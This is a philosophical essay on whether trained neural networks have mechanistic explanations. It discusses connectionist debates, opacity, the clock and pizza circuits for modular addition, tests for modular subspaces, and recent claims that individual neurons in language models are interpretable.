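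Researchers can also find a mechanism without starting from decomposition. Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery simulated how the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* follows a chemical to its source. They used simulated evolution to set the connections between two sensory neurons and two motor neurons, and obtained 77 successful circuits. The connections differed from circuit to circuit, but all 77 responded to the chemical in the same basic way. An increase in concentration led the worm to line up with the source, and a decrease made it turn away.

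These cases are good evidence that equations can describe mechanisms and that the search for mechanisms doesn't have to begin by taking a system apart. But in every case the explanation identifies components that do different things. Beer's four neurons make separate contributions, and the worm has separate neurons for sensing an increase and a decrease. Even in Elman's network, Zednik finds three distinct operations. He therefore shows that specialised contributions can turn up in unexpected places, but he doesn't show that a mechanistic explanation can do without them.

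### Are deep networks mechanisms at all?

Several recent papers apply the mechanist account to deep networks, which have many layers. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) argues that researchers can explain these networks by decomposition and localization if they choose the right parts. Single units are often poor candidates. Circuits, which are connected groups of units within a larger network, may be better, as may patterns of activity across many units. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have reported examples of both.

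This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field's explanations as causal, falsifiable and about the model itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field needs philosophers' help to examine its concepts and assumptions. "Mechanism" is an obvious concept to examine first.

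Rabiza considers a separate objection, that a deep network is an abstract specification and not a mechanism. Some mechanists require a complete explanation to specify all the relevant parts and operations, including the physical ones. But a deep network is usually software, and the computer that runs it multiplies large tables of numbers, so there is no physical object for each unit.

Rabiza argues that a description of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out physical details because they seldom matter to the question. Rabiza also argues that a computing system can be a mechanism because of what its components are for, even if we define it purely mathematically. For example, we explain what a Turing machine computes by describing its tape and the device that reads and writes on it, whether or not anyone has built the machine.

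The first answer is enough for a network that is running. A processor may use the same circuits to calculate the activity of one unit after another, but each result is a number held in the computer's memory, and altering it changes everything that depends on it. The objection would also apply to the network that computes "one or the other but not both" if we ran it on a laptop, even though each hidden unit in that network has an obvious function. So the objection gives no special reason to doubt explanations of networks whose units have no obvious function.

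Even if a network is a mechanism, it may not be the mechanism in someone's head. Van Gelder thought that a dynamical explanation of a network also explains human behaviour if researchers are using the network as a model of the mind and its paths correspond to the mind's. He wrote that "the overall structure of change" is what matters, so the units needn't correspond to neurons. One common way to check for correspondence is to compare the pattern of similarities among the network's representations with the pattern among the brain's. Grujičić objects that, in studies of object recognition, different measures of similarity match up different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and there is no agreed way to choose between the measures.

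### Words and research

A disagreement is merely verbal when both sides expect the same results from every experiment and would do their research in the same way. Much of the dispute over whether dynamical explanations are "mechanistic" is verbal in this sense. Van Gelder and Zednik agree about what Elman's plots look like, and they agree that the units and weights produce the paths. Van Gelder also allows that someone might explain the paths by the parts. They disagree about whether an explanation that mentions only the paths counts as mechanistic.

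Zednik (2018), in *Models and Mechanisms in Network Neuroscience*, grants that such labels may not matter in themselves, but worries that calling some models "non-mechanistic" hides how researchers combine different models. To study the worm's movement, Izquierdo and Beer reduced its wiring diagram to a small circuit, simulated that circuit in a body and then used equations to work out what individual neurons contributed. The diagram alone would not have explained the movement, and the equations would have had nothing to describe without the circuit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly argues for cooperation between mechanistic interpretability, which has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and theories of how training produces those mechanisms.

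Whether a uniform network has a mechanistic explanation is also partly a question about what "mechanistic" means. Once we know that the network's behaviour depends on how its units interact, and that no part has a separate function, no further experiment could settle whether the word applies.

Whether any part of a network has a separate job is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one network to another. Someone who follows Bechtel will look for groups of units or directions of activity, intervene on them one at a time, and expect each intervention to affect one aspect of the behaviour in much the same way across many inputs. Someone persuaded by Silberstein will expect the effects to vary with the context, and will spend more time measuring properties of the whole network.

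Researchers can also choose when to stop looking for parts. Van Gelder thought that setting aside how a network is put together was essential to understanding it. That may be right for someone who wants to know why a network tends to settle, or why it treats similar verbs alike. But an engineer who wants to correct the past tense of one verb without disturbing the others needs to know which weights to change, and a description of the path the network's state takes doesn't include them.

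## Whether an explanation must be one that people can understand

Bechtel and Richardson doubted that people can follow how a complex system works. Combined with a view about what explanations are for, this doubt becomes an argument:

1. An explanation must be able to give somebody understanding.
2. People can understand a complex system only through parts with separate roles.
3. Some networks have no such parts.
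4. A complete list of such a network's weights therefore explains nothing to us.

The conclusion would still follow even if the list were perfectly accurate. Whether a network lacks such parts is an empirical question, but the first two premises are about explanation and human understanding, and neither is obvious.

### The mechanism or a description of it

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is. Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver have used the word to mean the mechanism itself. In this sense, ice on a road explains a crash even if nobody finds out about the ice. Bechtel and Abrahamsen think of explaining as something scientists do, and for them an explanation is a representation of the mechanism, such as a diagram or a simulation, that somebody can reason with.

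Suppose a psychologist trains a network that happens to form past tenses by exactly the same steps as people, but nobody can work out what those steps are. In Salmon and Craver's sense, the explanation is the mechanism in people's heads, and the psychologist has an accurate model of it. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's sense, she has only the raw material for an explanation. So the premise that an explanation must be able to give understanding is false in the first sense of "explanation" and nearly true by definition in the second.

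Choosing Salmon and Craver's sense doesn't help the psychologist much, because she still can't tell whether her model is accurate. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley uses pocket calculators to illustrate the difficulty. The calculators use a different method of multiplication from the one children learn at school. They repeatedly halve one number, ignoring remainders, while doubling the other, then add up the doubled numbers that stand beside odd numbers in the halving sequence. For 13 × 12, the halving sequence is 13, 6, 3, 1 and the doubling sequence is 12, 24, 48, 96. Since 13, 3 and 1 are odd, the answer is 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. The school method gives the same answers, so nobody could discover the calculator's method from its answers.

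Berkeley therefore distinguishes models that match people's answers from models that also reach them by the same procedure. He suggests comparing the network with people on behaviour that the modeller did not train it to produce, perhaps including its mistakes. This comparison gives useful evidence, but the surest way to find out whether two procedures are the same is to know both. Even someone who thinks the mechanism itself is the explanation needs some understanding of the network to know that the mechanism is the right one.

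This difficulty disappears if we want to explain the network itself rather than a person, because its weights are certainly the right ones. The only remaining question is whether anyone can use them to track how a change spreads through the system, as Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen require. The premise that an explanation must be able to give understanding is reasonable for the explanations people give one another, but it doesn't follow that there is no reason why the network behaves as it does.

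### What is unit 123 for?

In the 1990s, psychologists argued over the related question of whether a network that behaves like a person explains anything about people. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help psychologists develop theories. A psychologist who simulates a theory has already proposed how people perform the task and wants to see whether the proposal works, but one who trains a network may have said very little about how people perform it, because backpropagation set the weights. Forster, in *Computational modeling and elementary process analysis in visual word recognition*, similarly argued that a simulation isn't an explanation unless it comes with a detailed theory of how the network performs its task.

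Christopher Green made the case in more detail in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998). Scientific theories often refer to things that nobody can observe, and Green thinks each of these things must do a specific job in the theory. Gregor Mendel never saw a gene, but each gene in his theory was responsible for a particular trait. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of memory has a short-term store, which holds a few items for as long as the person rehearses them, and a long-term store, which keeps items more or less permanently. Psychologists designed many experiments to block one store so they could observe the other on its own.

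Green contrasts these cases with the units of a network. A rule-based model of grammar has a rule for attaching nouns because the model would produce ungrammatical sentences without it. But there is probably no particular reason for a network to have unit 123, and the network would probably do just as well without it. A successful network with 326 units also wouldn't show that the mind uses 326 of anything, since 325 or 350 units might have worked equally well.

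Green also imagines a historian who trains a network to predict political uprisings. The inputs describe the economy, public morale and popular political ideas, and the outputs are possible results, such as a revolution or a few concessions. The historian says that the 72 hidden units between them form "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation". The network gets every case right. Green concludes that the historian has learned very little about revolutions, because nobody can interpret what happens between the inputs and the outputs.

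One response is to treat the units as simplified neurons. Green replies that most connectionists are reluctant to say this, and with good reason. Francis Crick and Chiko Asanuma listed five common properties of units that neurons rarely or never have. For example, a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do. Green thinks networks can be serious theories of cognition only if connectionists restrict them to principles known to be true of neurons.

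Another defence compares units to atoms, which physicists also introduced in enormous numbers to explain what they could see. Green answers that atoms are ordinary material objects, which we would eventually see if we looked closely enough, whereas nobody knows where to look for a unit. He has a fair point about location, but the comparison still weakens his requirement that every theoretical entity have its own job. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by the average effect of its molecules, without giving each molecule a separate role. Genetics has moved in the same direction since Mendel, and geneticists now link height to thousands of genetic variants, most of which make only a tiny difference.

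Green could reply that geneticists can at least find the same variant in different people, but if a modeller retrains a network from different random weights, unit 123 may respond to something else. That is a better reason to doubt that a theory of how people think could be about unit 123. But the theory could still be about something that stays the same each time the modeller trains the network.

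### Principles instead of units

Mark Seidenberg defended this possibility in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). He distinguished two uses of connectionism. Psychologists can use networks as a kind of statistical tool to implement theories they already have, or they can draw from connectionism a few general principles that apply to many subjects, such as reading and memory. Seidenberg thought the second use could produce theories that explain behaviour instead of merely describing it. McClelland (1988) had already argued in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence* that modelling helps to show what such principles imply for experiments.

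Seidenberg's example was a network that he and McClelland had trained to read words aloud. The theory it supported didn't mention particular units. It held that people have no mental dictionary with an entry for each word, and that a single process handles regular, irregular and made-up words. It also connected the known effects of how common a word is and whether similarly spelled words sound alike. In a network, both effects come from changes to the weights during training. Practice with "save" changes weights that "gave" also uses, but "have" needs some of those weights to be different.

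Replying to Green in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, Morris Goldsmith (1998) argued that Green had looked for the theory in the wrong place. "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models," he wrote. A modeller experiments with different networks, works out which of their properties matter, and states the theory in an article. Its terms describe how the network as a whole behaves, such as the stable states it settles into, rather than its units or weights.

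Goldsmith's main example is David Plaut and Tim Shallice's work on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. People with the disorder may read "river" as "ocean", an error of meaning, or "scandal" as "sandals", a visual error. Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice had produced the same mixture of errors by damaging a network that linked written words to their meanings. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice changed the number and arrangement of the units, the training procedure and the way they scored the answers, but the mixture of errors hardly changed. In all their networks, the meaning of each familiar word was an attractor, a stable pattern that the network settled into from similar patterns.

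Attractors explain why the two kinds of error occur together. Words that look alike start the network in similar states, and it normally settles from there into the right meaning. Damage shifts the boundaries between the regions that lead to different meanings, so the network may settle into the meaning of a word that looks similar, or into a neighbouring meaning.

This is a good answer to Green's complaint about the 326 units. Plaut and Shallice tested whether the number of units mattered and found that it made little difference. Green had anticipated the reply that only the general kind of network matters, and dismissed it as too weak to be worth testing. But the claim about attractors is stronger, because it makes a testable prediction that a network trained on the same words without forming attractors should not produce the same mixture of errors when damaged.

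Goldsmith and Green disagree less than they seem to. Green accepts that we learn something from a simulation if we can interpret what happens inside it, and his historian could also vary the number of hidden units and look for what the successful networks have in common. Goldsmith thinks modellers often manage this, though he admits there is much more to do.

Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, is less confident. He distinguishes a network's architecture, which is the layers and connections the modeller chose, from its functional architecture, which is how it divides up the task after training. Psychologists care about the functional architecture. Coltheart had argued that people read aloud by two routes, one that looks up whole words such as "yacht" and another that applies rules to made-up words such as "slint". Plaut and McClelland trained a network with 100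 hidden units to read both kinds of word, and found no evidence that any units had become dedicated to irregular words.

Coltheart pointed out that the training set contained about 700 irregular words, far more than the number of hidden units. With more units, the network might have divided the processing differently, so the finding may reflect an arbitrary choice by the modellers. Modellers can address this by varying that choice, as Plaut and Shallice did. But Coltheart preferred networks that psychologists wire by hand to express a theory they already have.

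Grainger and Jacobs (1998), in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, also recommend networks in which every unit has a clear meaning, such as McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model, which has a unit for every word. They correctly argue that Green's complaint applies only to networks with distributed hidden units. But a localist network is easy to understand because its designers decided in advance what each unit would stand for. It can show that their theory works, or that they left something out, but it is less likely to reveal a way of dividing the task that nobody had thought of.

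Green returned to the subject in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001). He reports that McCloskey compared networks to laboratory animals, which researchers use to learn about people when they can't experiment on people directly. Green objects that rats, unlike networks, share much of their physiology and evolutionary history with us, which gives researchers a reason to generalise from rats to people. He adds that running a network isn't really an experiment, because its results follow mathematically from the program. His first objection is serious, but the second matters less, because finding out what follows from a set of assumptions is one of the main reasons for building a model.

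Green also considers the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that scientific models are partly fictional, with convenient properties that nothing real has. He replies that some properties of a model must still be real, and that connectionists haven't said which. Plaut and Shallice's work suggests an answer, at least for reading. The attractors are supposed to be real, and the exact number of units is a convenience.

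### Understanding a network without dividing it up

The premise that people understand complex systems only through parts with separate roles is also too strong if it covers every kind of understanding. In Plaut and Shallice's explanation, an attractor is a state of the whole network, not a part of it, yet it helps us understand why damage causes two kinds of error. But we can't tell from the explanation which word a particular patient or damaged network will get wrong.

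People can also understand a network through its training procedure. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand this code well, while our understanding of the trained network is "massively more shallow". Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the rules for a brain's development and learning may also be much simpler than the resulting brain.

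*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes a similar proposal to specify a network by its architecture, its learning algorithm and the measure of success that the algorithm improves. The review notes that this omits the training data, which are far from compact. Knowing the code also helps mostly with general questions, such as why a network handles common verbs better than rare ones. To find out what it does with one unusual verb, we would usually have to train the network and test it.

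Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test of whether we understand more than the code. With the right concepts, they say, we could write a program that constructs a network that recognises images or plays Go, without training it. The network that computes "one or the other but not both" passes this test, since someone chose its weights by hand. So does the eight-unit memory network, because we can calculate its weights from the patterns we want it to store.

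People can build a network by training it, without knowing whether it has parts, so having built one is no evidence that they understand it. In 1989, philosophers often assumed that people would have to understand a mind's parts before they could build a mind. *Holism Without Tears* (McClamrock, 1989) begins with the question "If it doesn't come in parts, how are we going to build it?" Training has since provided one answer, at least for systems that recognise objects or play Go.

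McClamrock aimed to show that the mind may have parts after all. Hubert Dreyfus and Jerry Fodor both doubted that scientists could explain thinking by dividing it into parts, because any belief can affect any other. For example, the brand of coffee in a friend's kitchen might affect how you vote, if you know that people whose politics you respect are boycotting that brand.

McClamrock replies that information can come from anywhere in the mind and still reach a particular process through a narrow channel. His example is a picture that looks like random blotches until somebody says it shows a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. He suggests that the hint gives the visual system one extra input, the image of a dog to look for. Which image a person looks for may depend on anything they know, but vision itself receives only the picture and that image. Most of what we know doesn't reach it, which is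 why two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. McClamrock offers this only as a possible account of vision.

A densely connected network might have narrow channels too, if groups of its units affect one another only through a few directions of activity. This possibility is a reason to keep looking for parts, but it does not help us understand a system that has none. McClamrock grants that thinking could still prove impossible to divide into parts, and that only the success or failure of psychological theories will settle whether it is.

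Researchers can also learn how a network works by tracing its connections and changing them. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Nuno Goncalves and Andrew Welchman trained to judge which objects in a scene are nearer, using one image for each eye. The network has to match points in one image with the corresponding points in the other. When Goncalves and Welchman traced its weights, they found a strategy that nobody had designed but that can be explained briefly: the network relied more on negative weights to suppress false matches than on positive weights to detect true ones.

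It is also an explanation in terms of roles, although the negative weights are scattered through the network. The most specific explanations tend to describe roles. We can understand a network's general behaviour from its training or its attractors, but to explain how it solves a problem we usually describe operations with different roles. The premise about parts is therefore more plausible if it concerns detailed understanding and "part" includes a scattered set of weights or a direction of activity.

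Many people can share the work of understanding a system only if it has parts they can study separately. Perhaps no single engineer understands everything in an airliner, but one can understand the engines and another the brakes because the two affect each other in only a few ways. If a network has no such parts, even a thousand researchers will have no obvious way to divide it among themselves.

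### Not knowing the steps and not understanding them

In 2009, Humphreys defined opacity while writing about computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Philosophers now often apply the definition to networks. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything relevant to how it works. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of this.

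Opacity in this sense differs from being hard to understand. Anyone patient enough can check every step of the past-tense network, so it isn't opaque, but its answers may still be hard to understand. Berkeley's calculator is opaque to most of its users, who don't know its steps, but they know that it multiplies and can say what would happen if they changed one of the numbers. A network with billions of weights is usually both opaque in Humphreys' sense and hard to understand. The calculator example suggests that such a network could be made easier to understand without being made less opaque.

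Schoeman (2024) argues in *Epistemic Opacity* that opacity is an emergent feature that networks share with brains and may not be a problem to solve. Schoeman counts a property as emergent partly because scientists have difficulty explaining it satisfactorily. Anything opaque easily meets that condition, so calling opacity emergent adds little. We also can't tell from the comparison with brains whether the difficulty is permanent, since neuroscientists are still learning how brains work.

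### A lack of tools or a fixed limit?

The three stored patterns of the eight-unit memory network make it easy to see why the network repairs errors, which is hard to see from its table of weights. Both describe the same network, so this sort of opacity depends on the description.

Suppose a box has eight lights, each on or off. Someone has decided what follows each of its 256 possible states by tossing a coin for every light, 2,048 tosses in all. A person who has memorised what follows 255 of the states can only guess what follows the last one, and will get half the lights right on average. No training or new concept would help, because there is no pattern to find.

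To tell a lack of tools from a fixed limit, researchers could test whether people improve. They could let people study a network, give some of them a new way of describing it, and then ask everyone to predict what it will do with new inputs or after changes to its weights. People who know the memory network's patterns should do much better than people who have only its weights, but nobody should do better than chance on unseen states of the box of lights. Chase and Simon found the same contrast between chess experts' memory for real positions and for random ones.

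Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to think that trained networks are unlike the box of lights. They argue that the thing to explain about a network is how it generalises to cases it wasn't trained on. It can do this only by using regularities in the training data, and they define structure as whatever allows a description shorter than the full list of observations. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* mentions a study in which researchers could predict as many as 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%.

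But a shorter description isn't always understandable. If the past-tense network could be shortened by the same proportion, 38 weights would still be left, and a network with a billion weights would still have 50 million. Even a very short description may not help people understand. A few lines of code can print the digits of π, but someone who knows the code still has to calculate the thousandth digit to say what it is. A network's training program and data also describe its weights exactly, but we would still have to run the program to find out what they are.

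A fixed limit would also be hard to prove. Lillicrap and Kording allow that the brain may have no compact description under any realistic assumption. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that no consistent system of axioms can prove that a particular string of digits has a shortest description longer than a certain length, which depends on the axioms. So although most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, we can't expect a proof that this is true of the weights of a particular very large network, only repeated failures to find a shorter description.

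Green trained a network, LOGINET2, to transform statements in logic and wrote that nobody could describe its hidden units' activity in logical terms. Berkeley and his colleagues analysed a different network, trained to judge whether arguments were valid, and found that many of the rules it had developed closely resembled those in logic textbooks. This shows that hidden units can look meaningless until someone finds the right way to examine them, though it doesn't prove that Green was wrong about LOGINET2.

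A short description, such as the rule "add -ed", can be useful without being right in every case. Researchers could measure how accurately people predict a network's behaviour from descriptions of different lengths. If new concepts let people predict more and more from short descriptions, the difficulty was at least partly a lack of tools. If accuracy stayed low until the descriptions were too long for anyone to follow, despite years of work on new concepts, a fixed limit would be the more likely explanation.

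## How far trained networks can be taken apart

Researchers have explained at least one trained network almost completely by finding the right concepts to describe its activity. They have had partial success with larger networks, and they disagree about what counts as a part of a network.

### A network that adds by turning angles

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, as hours start again after 12, so 50 + 80 is 17. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about which numbers were larger. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorised these, but after much more training it got nearly all the other sums right too.

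Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle, so that each number becomes an angle. If the numbers go round the circle *k* times before they repeat, the angle for *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. It then combines the values for *a* and *b* according to two standard identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

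$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This gives it the angle of the sum. Finally, it scores every possible answer *c* by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is highest when *c* lies at the same angle as *a* + *b*. With *k* = 1, for example, 50 lies at 159.3 degrees and 80 at 254.9 degrees. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, which is the angle of 17.

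With one value of *k*, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore does the same calculation with five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies (their term for the values of *k*) made the network perform worse, while removing the others did no harm. Most of the 512 hidden units also responded mainly to one of the five. The network therefore has parts with separate functions, but these parts are waves and groups of units, and looking for the unit that adds 50 and 80 would not have revealed them.

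Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that small changes to a network's design lead it to produce the same answers by a different method, which they called the "pizza" in contrast to Nanda's "clock". The pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 50 and 80, the midpoint's direction is 207.1 degrees, and doubling that gives 414.2 degrees as before. But if the two points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. Pizza networks therefore give less certain answers for such pairs, which helps researchers tell the two methods apart.

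In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Whether two networks add "in the same way" therefore depends partly on how much detail we include.

### Three tests for separate parts

The addition network was a favourable case because mathematicians already knew how to add with angles. For messier tasks, researchers have to search for the parts. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for them in three increasingly flexible ways.

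A layer of two units is enough to show the difference. Suppose it has to carry a number *x* for one task and a number *y* for another:

- Unit 1 carries *x* and unit 2 carries *y*. Each task has its own unit.
- Unit 1 carries *x* + *y* and unit 2 carries *x* − *y*. Silencing either unit damages both tasks. But the sum of the two activities depends only on *x*, and their difference only on *y*, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the tasks.
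- Unit 1 carries *x* + *y* and unit 2 carries *y*. The directions for *x* and *y* are now only 45 degrees apart, and no pair of perpendicular axes separates the tasks cleanly. A linear map that changes the angles between directions does, since subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives *x*.

The tests are nested, so any division by units also counts as a division by rotation, and any division by rotation also counts as a division by linear map. Saha and colleagues limited how much a linear map could stretch some directions relative to others. Without this limit, a map could magnify a tiny difference, along with any noise, until the difference looked like a separate part.

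They then checked each division by ablation, which means disabling a part and measuring what the network can no longer do. They looked for a double dissociation, in which damaging one part impairs only one task and damaging another part impairs only a second task. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or 0 if the result is negative.

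The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 simple tasks. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with nothing in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks had softplus units, whose activity stays near zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones. Others had tanh units, whose activity follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

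| Networks and tasks | By units | By rotation | By linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, judging motion or colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

The softplus and tanh networks both got over 95% of trials right on every task, but only the softplus networks had units that specialized by task. In those networks, 74% of the units varied much more during one of the two tasks than during the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. A computer search for a better way to assign the tanh units to tasks raised the index only from 0.00 to 0.08. So networks that perform the same tasks can differ in whether their units specialize, depending on the activation function.

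The motion and colour figures come from a second experiment, in which ten tanh networks received moving coloured stimuli and had to judge either the motion or the colour. The intact networks were about 87% accurate. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 51% on motion, which is about chance, and to 84% on colour. Removing the colour subspace reduced accuracy to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. Subtracting the larger unintended drop (3.6 percentage points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4) gives an index of 0.28. The highest possible index here is about 0.37, because that is the drop from 87% to chance.

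But when Saha and colleagues removed everything outside the motion and colour subspaces, accuracy on both tasks fell to about 72%. Both judgments therefore also depended on a large shared remainder, whose organisation nobody has yet worked out. This result fits Bechtel's idea of an integrated system better than the idea of two independent modules.

### Did the search create the parts?

A flexible enough search might find a division in any network. Saha and colleagues also helped their method by scoring the current division every 100 rounds of training, using a rough measure of dissociation, and keeping the best one. They started each linear map from the rotation they had already found. The higher figures for more flexible methods therefore partly result from the procedure, although the final accuracies come from new trials.

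The paper's appendix describes several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The method also failed, as it should, when one task was the same as the other with a delay added, or shared its main calculation. In these cases the index never rose above about 0.05 in either type of network, even with the most favourable settings.

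These controls make it very unlikely that the dissociation is an artifact of the linear maps. However, they don't show that the networks' most natural parts correspond to the tasks, because the researchers chose the tasks first and then searched for matching subspaces. A useful further test would be to find the motion subspace in one set of tasks and see whether removing it has the predicted effect in another.

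The paper's results for image and language models need more caution, because Saha and colleagues describe these models' subspaces in the abstract as dissociating under ablation, but what they measured was retrieval. For images, they looked for one subspace for content, such as the objects in a scene, and another for artistic style. For each test image, they then found the 99 closest images in each subspace. In the model Swin Base, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. Neighbours in the content subspace shared its content five times as often as those in the style subspace. When the researchers divided the representation by units instead, both ratios were close to 1, the value that indicates no separation.

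They obtained similar results for grammar and meaning in three language models, the largest of which, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion weights. The main exception among the image models was the ResNet family, where style retrieval was weak from every subspace. Shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios for Swin Base back to about 1, so the separation in that model was not simply an artifact of the method either.

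Retrieval shows that the information is present in separate subspaces, but not that the model uses it that way. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction for each judgment that accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the strength of the evidence. Yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They acknowledge that the image and language results still need behavioural tests, such as removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can still recognise textures but not objects.

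### Splitting a classifier by its answers

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) used a different test. They took networks that sort texts or images into categories and tried to build a smaller network for each category from the original units. They kept the weights fixed and learned which units could be left out of each smaller network. They then combined the smaller networks' answers and compared them with the original network's.

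They made this comparison on the inputs where the original was least certain, because a rough copy can agree with it on all the easy cases. A network passed if three conditions held:

- The combined answers differed from the original's on at most 10% of the least certain fifth of inputs, after allowing for sampling error.
- No two small networks had too many units in common. The units they shared could make up at most half of all the units that either used.
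- Each small network left out at least 30% of the original.

Lee and colleagues tested a small version of the language model BERT on two tasks. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, its answers differed on 5.2% of the uncertain cases, or 6.4% with the allowance, so it passed. When it sorted news stories into four categories, they differed on 21.3%, so it failed. Both image networks, one of them a ResNet, also failed. These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests, which reports that language models largely preserve their behaviour while image models often do not.

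Lee and colleagues conclude that whether a network can be decomposed depends on its architecture. But architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because the same architecture passed on one language task and failed on the other. To explain the difference, they suggest that each of the four news categories has to cover a wider range of meanings, though they acknowledge that the two tasks also differ in subject and vocabulary.

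Even the successful case is weak evidence for separate parts. Each small network kept half of the original's units, and the two most similar ones shared 36% of the units that either used. Two halves chosen at random would share about 33%. So the result shows that half the units are enough for each category, but it hardly shows that each category has its own units. The comparison with another pruning method is more informative. The networks that method produced differed from the original on only 1% of the uncertain cases, but they kept almost exactly the same units for every category.

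The failures don't show that the image networks lack parts either. Lee and colleagues divided networks only by units or weights and never rotated the axes, so networks like Saha's tanh networks could fail their test and still have separate subspaces. They also assumed that each answer should have its own part. Bechtel warned against this kind of assumption when discussing the Watt governor, whose parts do not match the steps an engineer would list in advance. An image network might have one part for fur and another for wheels, and use each for several categories.

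### The dispute over single neurons

While some researchers looked for subspaces, others returned to the individual hidden units of language models, called neurons. Most of the field had given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several features was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than neurons packs them into overlapping directions. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several features for other reasons, for example because the features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons' axes. A rotation will separate the features in that case, but when there are more features than neurons, no rotation can give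 each feature its own axis.

Researchers therefore began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a much larger dictionary. They then studied the dictionary items instead of the neurons.

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this detour was mostly unnecessary. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the evidence for superposition in image models, which he now thinks he misread. In a preliminary survey of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A similar effort he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

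Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are not adjacent. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

A "pole" is one sign of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. If the two signs were independent, about 81% of neurons would have a single job for each sign. Cammarata also says the estimate depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses he includes, and advises against relying on the exact number.

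*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each word or fragment of a word. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' activity at each step, prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell a passage in which the neuron fires from a random one with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable loss in performance.

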